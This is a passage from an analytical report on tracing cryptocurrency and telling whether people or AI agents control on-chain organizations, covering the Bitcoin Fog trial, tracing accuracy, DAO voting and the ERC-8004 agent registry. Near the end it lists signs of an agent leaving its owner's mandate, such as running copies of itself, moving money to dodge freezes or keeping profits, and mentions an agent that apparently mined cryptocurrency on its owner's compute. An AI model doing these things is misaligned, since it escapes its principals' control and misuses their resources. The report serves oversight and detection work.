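*United States v. Sterlingov* is probably the best-known case in which a defendant attacked attribution software in court. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national arrested in April 2021, of running Bitcoin Fog, an early mixer. L33tz and Baydakova, who covered his appeal, report the government's claim that nearly $336 million worth of bitcoin passed through the mixer, and that $78 million of this was connected to Silk Road and other darknet markets. A jury convicted him in 2024 of conspiring to launder money and of breaking money transmission laws, and the judge sentenced him to 12.5 years in prison.

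Prosecutors had to show that certain addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog and that Bitcoin Fog belonged to Sterlingov. They relied on Reactor, a program from Chainalysis, the market leader in tracing, to identify the mixer's addresses. Reactor built the Bitcoin Fog cluster using the multi-input heuristic, rules about how particular services behave, and information from outside the ledger.

At a 2023 hearing, Chainalysis witness Elizabeth Bisbee said she was unaware of scientific evidence for the software's accuracy, and the company had no statistical error rate to offer. Sterlingov's lawyers called the method junk science and wanted to inspect the code. Lexhost's *The New Phrenology* compares blockchain tracing to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. The methods it criticizes include the multi-input heuristic, which CoinJoins can fool, and the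 behavioral rules, which it calls untested.

Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence anyway in February 2024. US judges consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert testimony, but they can admit testimony without one. Moss gave weight to the wide acceptance of the multi-input heuristic and to investigators' experience that other records tended to confirm Reactor's results.

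That experience is evidence that Reactor's labels are correct, but it shows little about how complete they are. When investigators subpoena an exchange, the exchange can confirm that an address belongs to the service or customer Reactor linked it to. It won't list the addresses Reactor missed.

Identifying the mixer's addresses did not reveal who ran it, so prosecutors relied largely on ordinary records, including payments for the mixer's web domain that they traced through exchange accounts. They also used an "IP overlap" analysis, which looks for the same IP addresses in the logs of different accounts. ZippFeed's *Bitcoin Fog Appeal Puts DOJ's Global Crypto Jurisdiction Theory on Trial* says that the appeal judges challenged the reliability of this analysis. Unrelated people can share an IP address, for instance by using the same VPN, so an overlap alone is fairly weak evidence.

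Sterlingov's appeal also disputes whether Washington was the right place to try him. *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence* (Keely, 2025) reports his claims that prosecutors never tied him to a crime in the district and that their forensic evidence was circumstantial. The government's link to Washington includes a handful of transactions that undercover agents made there. The appeals court heard the case on 12 May 2026 and "didn't seem sure which way to come down" (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial*). It doesn't seem to have ruled yet. If Sterlingov wins on where he was tried, the decision may not settle anything about tracing.

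### Checking the labels against seized records

The best independent evidence was published after the trial. In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) compared Chainalysis' labels with the records of three illegal services that police had seized: the mixer BestMixer and the darknet markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. After interviewing front-line investigators about how they use tracing software, they compared the addresses that the software and the records had in common, the flows of money, and the roles of different addresses.

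Two measures matter here:

precision = correctly labeled addresses / all labeled addresses

coverage = correctly labeled addresses / all addresses the service really used

Lubbertsen and colleagues found fewer than 0.5% false positives, but coverage was erratic. They describe the labels as a reliable lower bound, between 24.54% and 94.85% accurate across the three services. Coverage changed over time and depended largely on whether Chainalysis had identified certain key addresses.

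If we read both figures as shares of addresses, a service with 10,000 addresses could have as few as 2,454 of them labeled, and at most about a dozen of those labels would be wrong. An investigator can usually trust a name on an address. But if payments through the labeled addresses add up to $1 million, the service could have handled $4 million.

It is less clear whether these results apply to other services or to other companies' software. When Lubbertsen and colleagues added a second tracing company, they found the results hard to generalize. One objection, made in an essay on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC, is that the test was "in-sample", meaning it checked the method on cases its makers already knew about, which can make a method look better than it is. This concern is reasonable because tracing companies had good reason to study such notorious services.

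Chainalysis cites this research when it advertises "proven accuracy and coverage." The accuracy claim is fair for these three services, but "proven coverage" overstates the results, because the low end of the coverage range is below 25%.

None of the three resembled a small AI-run organization that pays for computing in stablecoins. They were large and criminal, and police had already examined them closely. Coverage would probably be lower for an organization that nobody has had a reason to investigate. Precision is harder to guess because the rules for grouping Ethereum addresses are different.

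### Labels that arrive late or not at all

Without seized records, researchers can still check whether two sources agree. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) did this for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. Of the addresses the researchers had identified, 51% also carried a ransomware label from a tracing company whose data they had not used. Few of these addresses were public, so the overlap is encouraging. The company had no ransomware label for the other 49%, and it is impossible to say how many of those it had missed and how many the researchers had got wrong.

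Tagging one address doesn't always identify a large cluster, either. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) draws on 30,424 payment addresses used in cybercrime. For 40% of the criminal groups it covers, the multi-input heuristic found no further addresses.

Such errors can badly distort revenue estimates. The researchers found a way to see possibly all the ransoms paid to DeadBolt, which attacked servers, and put its revenue at $2.47 million. If they had used only the addresses visible through two popular internet scanners, they would have estimated about $63,000, a thirty-ninth of that. Other methods can overestimate revenue. If a criminal keeps money at an exchange and the analyst doesn't notice, the total may include money belonging to the exchange's other customers.

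Labels also tend to come late. In early 2024, Chainalysis estimated that illicit addresses had received $24.2 billion in 2023. A year later, *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (Chainalysis, 2025) put the 2023 figure at $46.1 billion. The company had learned more about who owned which addresses, though the ledger itself had not changed. It also added $8.7 billion to its 2022 figures after a court convicted the head of the exchange FTX of fraud.

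The same company concedes that when ordinary drug dealers take payment in crypto, their transactions are "virtually indistinguishable" from legal ones on the ledger. Investigators need outside information to tell them apart.

Some currencies hide the sender, the recipient or the amount. Analysts then lose most of the patterns they use to build clusters, and a name has to come from somewhere else, such as an exchange that bought or sold the currency. So far this seems to be a smaller problem than we might expect. FATF cites a Chainalysis estimate that stablecoins, which mostly move on transparent ledgers, made up 84% of the $154 billion in illicit transactions in 2025. (The estimate is likely to leave out much of what these currencies hide.)

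### A known thief and little money back

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.46 billion in crypto from the exchange Bybit. FATF calls it the largest single theft of virtual assets in history. The case is useful because investigators did very well in one respect and very badly in another.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Naming the thief | The FBI publicly blamed North Korea within a week, and FATF also attributes the theft to it |
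| Following the money | The thieves moved it through mixers, bridges and more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets. In April 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 69% was still traceable and 28% had "gone dark" |
| Getting it back | 3.8% by June 2025, or about $55 million |

The recovery figure comes from FATF's 2025 update, which Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks* reproduces. There doesn't seem to be a more recent total. The 3.8% figure may overstate the amount recovered. Zhou had reported in April that 3.84% of the money was frozen, so if the two figures describe the same money, some of it may not have been returned yet.

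Knowing who did it helped very little in recovering the money. North Korea would not answer a subpoena, and the FBI's announcement did not give anyone the private keys. Tracing was more useful because exchanges and stablecoin issuers could use it to identify which deposits to stop. But they could only stop money that reached them, and the money became harder to follow each day it kept moving. In March, Zhou had estimated that about 89% of it was traceable.

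A stablecoin issuer can freeze money even when nobody has identified its owner, but a victim may still need a court to order the issuer to return any of it.

North Korea is an extreme example of an owner that is publicly known but out of reach. The gap between identifying an owner and reaching it would be narrower for an organization with a founder in California and a server in Virginia, because a court can put pressure on both.

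### When software holds the key

Investigators normally attribute a group of addresses to the person or company that controls the private keys. If an AI agent holds the keys, investigators who make no mistakes may still name someone who only supplied part of the system.

| Whose name they find | How they might find it | What evidence that party could supply | What might stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
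| The developer | Exchange records for the agent's first funds, or an account where the code is stored | The agent's code and instructions, and any copy of the key | Whether the developer still controls it |
| The host | IP addresses in a supplier's logs, or the agent's payments for computing | Billing details, login records and perhaps the contents of the server | Whether the customer who pays the bill also gives the orders |
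| The wallet provider | A label on the cluster that contains the agent's address | The account holder's identity, spending limits and a record of approvals | Who wrote the agent's instructions |
| Nobody | Every trail stops at an address or a closed account | Only the ledger and whatever the agent's suppliers kept | Who started it, and whether that person is still involved |

Suppose the translation agent cheats its customers, and the police trace its payments to a cloud company. The company's billing records list a programmer in Chicago. He says he built the agent, sold it last year by giving the buyer the key, and forgot to cancel the server. The police can't use the ledger to disprove this, because handing over a key leaves no transaction. But the server's login records might show that he has logged in every week since the supposed sale, which would make his story hard to believe.

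A wallet provider that holds the agent's key probably knows who opened the account, but a company that only publishes wallet software may know nothing about the people or programs that use it. Marino and Juels list custodial wallets, where the provider holds the key, among the few points where someone can still exert control.

Labels can be especially misleading when a wallet company holds the keys of many agents. A tracing company might correctly label a cluster of 10,000 agents' addresses with the wallet company's name. A test of precision would count every label as right, but a customer cheated by one of the agents would learn only which company to subpoena, not which agent had cheated her.

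Agents also leave traces off the ledger that a careful person might avoid. Every time an agent buys data from a website, the seller's server receives the request's IP address. That address may belong to a data center rather than the agent's owner, but the data center bills its customers, and its billing records could help identify the owner. An agent that makes 500 small purchases a day creates 500 opportunities for someone to log useful information.

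The hardest case is an agent that no single company hosts. Marino and Juels describe how ElizaOS, which makes software for building agents, partnered with the Oasis blockchain network to let developers run agents on a network of computers whose protected hardware keeps the agents' activity confidential. They warn that if such an agent also operates under a pseudonym, there may be no way, even in principle, to identify or disable it.

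They are right about the agent, but investigators may still be able to identify the person who launched it. Somebody wrote its instructions and paid to put it on the network, possibly with money from an exchange that has a copy of their passport. If that person has died or lost interest, investigators could correctly name the founder of an organization that no person now runs.

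## Telling who or what directs an on-chain organization

An investigator who has identified an organization's founder may still not know who makes its decisions. In an ordinary company, finding out usually means questioning people or reading their emails. A DAO is easier to start investigating because its public smart contracts show which addresses may change its code or spend its money, and how many votes each address has.

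### Who can change the code and spend the money

Many smart contracts come in two parts. Users deal with a contract at a fixed address, which passes their requests to a second contract that contains the working code. Whoever has the right to upgrade the system can replace the second contract without moving the money.

The ledger shows which address can upgrade the DAO's contracts. If it is the DAO's timelock, an upgrade normally needs a vote and a waiting period. If it is an ordinary address, whoever has its private key can rewrite the rules alone, perhaps including the rule that the treasury pays out only after a vote. An outsider should check who can make upgrades before counting votes.

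Treasuries often use a multisig, a contract that pays only when enough of the addresses on its list approve. Suppose a DAO's multisig lists seven addresses and requires four of them to approve a payment. An outsider can read the seven addresses, see which four approved each payment, and notice when the list changes.

But the seven addresses may not belong to seven people. If the founder has four of the keys, he can control the treasury alone, and so can an AI agent if he gives it those four keys. Some organizations use cryptography to divide one key among several people or computers. The ledger then shows a single ordinary signature, however many took part.

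### How few voters decide

Even if no one can bypass the votes, very few people may control a DAO with thousands of token holders. Many holders delegate, which means they keep their tokens but let another address vote for them.

*Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) measured how concentrated token holdings and voting power were in five DAOs, using governance records up to 19 June 2025. It used Gini coefficients, which are 0 when everyone has the same amount and approach 1 when one holder has everything. For token holdings, the coefficient was above 0.99 in Aave, Compound, Uniswap and ENS (the Ethereum Name Service, which gives addresses readable names), and 0.75 in Nouns, which auctions digital collectibles. For voting power, all the coefficients exceeded 0.94.

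A high Gini coefficient isn't very surprising where anyone can hold a few cents' worth of tokens. The smallest number of delegates who together hold half of the delegated voting power is more informative. It was 16 in Uniswap, 13 in Compound and 1 in ENS. The ENS figure is so extreme that it would be worth checking whether that delegate actually votes.

Other studies examined votes on individual proposals. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters with more than 5% of the total vote on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), as few as three to five voters can determine most outcomes in Compound and Uniswap. This is fewer than the 13 and 16 that Messias and Ide found, probably because many large delegates don't vote on every proposal.

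These studies mostly count addresses, which can overstate or understate how concentrated power is. An exchange's address may hold tokens for thousands of customers, so ownership looks more concentrated than it is. But the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Polychain each had two addresses among Compound's most popular delegates, so 13 delegates may represent fewer than 13 independent parties.

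Delegates are also hard to identify. Messias and Ide tried to match 86,445 delegates listed on the voting site Tally with people who had posted on DAO forums, and could do so reliably for only 445, or about 0.5%. Many of the rest had presumably never posted. The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* describes European Central Bank research that used data from 2022 and 2023 to study the top 100 token holders and top 20 voters in each of four DAOs. Most of the top voters were delegates, and the researchers couldn't identify many of them.

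### Votes that an AI casts

When a few delegates decide most votes, an AI could direct a DAO without holding many tokens if those delegates followed its advice or let it vote for them. *Toward Web 4.0* proposes limiting AI agents to a fixed share of a DAO's voting power, and reports that no current DAO enforces such a limit. Enforcing one would be difficult because the DAO would first have to know which voters were AI agents.

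*DAO-AI* (2025) tested how an AI would vote on 3,382 DAO proposals. Its simulated votes matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. The winning side had 94% of the votes on average, so many outcomes must have been easy to guess. The test shows that the AI usually sided with the majority, not that it voted wisely. An AI delegate with this voting record would look like a conventional human delegate.

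*QOC DAO* (2025) sketches a DAO that AI agents would run, but does not report on a working one. Each agent would represent a group with a stake in the DAO, such as its users, and score every proposal against a set of weighted criteria. The DAO would then accept the combined result without human review. Whoever chooses the criteria and their weights would still have a lot of influence over the decisions, so an outsider who looked only at the votes might overestimate the agents' independence.

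Nobody seems to have published a count of working AI delegates or of proposals written by AI. AI-written proposals would be especially hard to count, because the ledger can show who submitted a proposal but not who drafted it. The record is the same whether a delegate asks a chatbot to improve two sentences or submits whatever the chatbot produces.

### Whether a transaction shows that an AI is acting

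A valid signature proves that somebody or something used the private key, but it doesn't show how the decision was made. This problem extends well beyond DAOs.

*SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI agents for blockchains into three types. Conversational agents only answer questions, such as how much ether a user has. Instruction-following agents turn a command like "Swap 1 ETH for USDC" into a transaction. Goal-directed agents choose their own trades to pursue an aim such as maximizing returns. Romandini and colleagues considered this last type largely experimental in 2025.

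A person who wants to swap 1 ether can do it by hand or tell an instruction-following agent to do it. A goal-directed agent can also decide to make the same swap on its own. The ledger may show identical trades in all three cases, though an AI made the decision only in the last. An AI can also choose every payment while a human signs each one without reading it. Estimates of agent activity depend heavily on how an agent is defined. When Hodge applied two tests for AI agents to x402 payers, he attributed about 12 times as much money to agents under the lenient test as under the strict one.

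Researchers have had more evidence to work with on websites, where the owner can watch how a visitor behaves. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested detectors built to separate humans from bots. Some misclassified AI agents, because an agent operates a real browser and adapts to the page instead of following a script. Two of the more sophisticated detectors classified 39.1% and 34.5% of the agents as human.

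A simpler detector, XGBoost, caught every agent in the test, but it relied on incidental details such as the absence of scrolling and mouse movements. The researchers call this brittle, and a developer could presumably evade it by adding fake scrolling. They consider the agents' pauses to think before each action a better clue.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tries to tell AI agents apart by the timing of their traffic, the technical details of their connections and their behavior in the browser.

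Most of these clues never reach a blockchain. A transaction contains no mouse movements, and Ethereum adds transactions in batches about 12 seconds apart, so the ledger doesn't show a five-second pause for thought. A website that sells data to an agent could still collect some of these clues, so it may know that its customer is an AI even though the ledger shows only a payment of 3 cents.

The ledger shows regular timing, repeated amounts and round-the-clock activity, but these are signs of automation, not necessarily of AI. Marino and Juels propose adapting existing fraud-detection systems to look for AI agents. But Allen and colleagues find that AI tools for analyzing blockchains work best in controlled settings with ample training data, and there are few confirmed examples of AI-run organizations to train them on.

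### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector would have trouble finding AI-run organizations if they are rare. Suppose that 1 cluster in 10,000 is AI-run, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (All these figures are invented.) Out of a million clusters, 100 are AI-run and 999,900 are not:

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

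The detector raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are correct, or about one in 106. An investigator who took a day to check each alarm would need months to find one AI-run organization.

The same detector is much more useful if the investigator starts with a better list:

| Share of clusters that are AI-run | True alarms per million clusters | False alarms per million clusters | Chance that an alarm is correct |
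|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

So it makes sense to use a detector on organizations already under suspicion, for example because a supplier reported that its customer seemed to be a machine. Using it to search the whole ledger would mostly waste time.

A second test can help too. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 90 of the 95 true alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones would remain, so nearly half the alarms would be correct. But the mistakes would probably be related, since a trading script that runs all night could fool both a test based on timing and one based on the number of transactions. The clusters themselves may also be wrong, since they can mistakenly combine an AI agent's addresses with a human's.

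### A registry that agents join voluntarily

Outsiders could rely on owners to identify their AI agents instead of trying to detect them. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for doing this on Ethereum-type blockchains. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

An owner registers an agent by sending a transaction to the identity registry, a smart contract that gives the agent a number and a transferable token. The owner can add a link to a file listing the agent's name, description, services and addresses. A reputation registry collects feedback from customers. A third registry, for validation, is supposed to hold the results of independent checks, such as repeating the agent's work.

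The contracts check very little of this. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's payment address starts out as its owner's address, and that changing it requires a signature from the new address. This stops an owner from claiming somebody else's wallet as the agent's payment address. But nobody checks whether the description is true or whether there is an AI behind the entry. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later text of the proposal, states that the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless. It relies on feedback and validation to check them, but Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry operating on the three blockchains they studied.

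They collected every registration on those blockchains up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

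On these figures, only about 12,000 of the entries, or 7%, have a valid file that declares a service. Some of those services may not work, so the share of active agents could be even lower.

The earliest entries contained even less information. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000, which appeared within eight hours of the launch, and could retrieve a readable description for only 72 agents. The 10,000 entries belonged to 394 wallets, ten of which held more than half.

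Registration is cheap and open to everyone, so large numbers of entries don't mean much. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes one wallet that registers many agents from many wallets that each register one. The second pattern fits people collecting free tokens, and limiting how many agents each address can register wouldn't stop it. But a wallet with many entries isn't always suspicious. Xiong and colleagues found a wallet linked to a platform called Nookplot that received 6,975 entries and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses, presumably those of its users.

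The feedback is a poor substitute for checking. An agent's owner cannot rate it from the same address, but he can create another one, and reviewers don't have to prove that they ever used the agent. The contract also accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

moves the average to any target, *t*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. The standard's text warns against using unfiltered averages and expects specialist services to select trustworthy reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that the system for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

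Ethereum's *ERC-8126* proposal would add some of the missing checks by verifying agents in five ways and giving each a risk score from 0 to 100. Gong discusses "Know Your Agent" checks, a counterpart to the identity checks that banks run on customers. He wants people who deal with an agent to be able to find out who authorized an action and what limits the agent was under, and to later reconstruct what happened. That information would tell an outsider much more about who is in charge than an ERC-8004 entry does.

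ERC-8126 covers only agents that already have an entry in the ERC-8004 registry, and registration is optional. An unregistered agent can still trade, and its transactions look the same as a registered agent's. It mostly gives up some publicity, whereas a business that skips the company register gives up legal personality. Losing publicity might matter to an AI-run organization looking for customers, but not to one that wants to avoid attention.

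This could change if many suppliers refused to deal with unlisted agents, but an agent could still use a human's account or deal with less careful suppliers. For now, the registry lists agents whose owners want them to be found, plus a great many empty entries. It would also make poor training data for a detector, because most entries are not working AI agents.

### Signs of a change in direction

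An organization can also start under human direction and later depart from it. Gong argues that checking whether someone authorized an agent is no longer enough, and that each important step must also stay within the mandate of the agent's principal, the person or organization it acts for. Some departures might show up on the ledger, but all the likely signs have innocent explanations.

| Change on the ledger | Why it might matter | Innocent explanation |
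|---|---|---|
| New signers on the treasury, or a new address with upgrade rights | Someone other than the principals may have gained control | A signer resigned or replaced a lost key |
| A shorter waiting period before payments or upgrades | People have less time to stop a harmful decision | The DAO wants to fix security flaws faster |
| Different payees, or payments at unusual times or in unusual amounts | The agent may be following new goals or a thief's instructions | The organization changed suppliers or updated its software |
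| Payments for computing that the mandate doesn't cover | The agent may be running copies of itself or doing other work | The business is growing, or has bought a backup server |
| A move from stablecoins into ether | The agent may be trying to avoid a freeze | A supplier wants ether, or the owner expects its price to rise |
| The owner stops receiving profits | The agent may be keeping the money for itself | The owner is reinvesting, or has started using another address |

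Payments for computing may be the most interesting of these, because an agent that kept running without its owner would need computing power from somewhere. But an agent can also misuse computing power that its owner already pays for, as the one at Alibaba apparently did to mine cryptocurrency, and then there might be no unusual payment to notice.

No published work seems to have measured how well any of these signs works as a warning. To test one, researchers would have to compare how often it appears in ordinary organizations and in organizations known to have departed from their principals' direction, but they have very few known cases of such departures to work with.

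Ordinary organizations would probably set off many alarms. As a rough guide, Liu's data show that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum changed owners within about two weeks. An alarm for ownership changes would have gone off for almost a fifth of the agents, even though many of these transfers were probably just platforms delivering registrations to their users.

Outsiders also need to know what an organization was supposed to do. If a DAO votes to spend 50,000 in stablecoins on a security review and the money goes to a cloud company, anyone who recognizes the company's address can see the mismatch. A private business usually doesn't publish such instructions. If its agent starts spending $3,000 a month on computing instead of $1,000, the owner may know immediately that something is wrong, but an outsider can only guess.

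The most important change, from human to AI control, may leave no trace. Suppose a founder reads every payment request from his AI agent and rejects about one in twenty. After a year without problems, he stops reading them and approves everything. The ledger still shows his signature on each payment, and the only difference is that the requests he would have rejected now go through.
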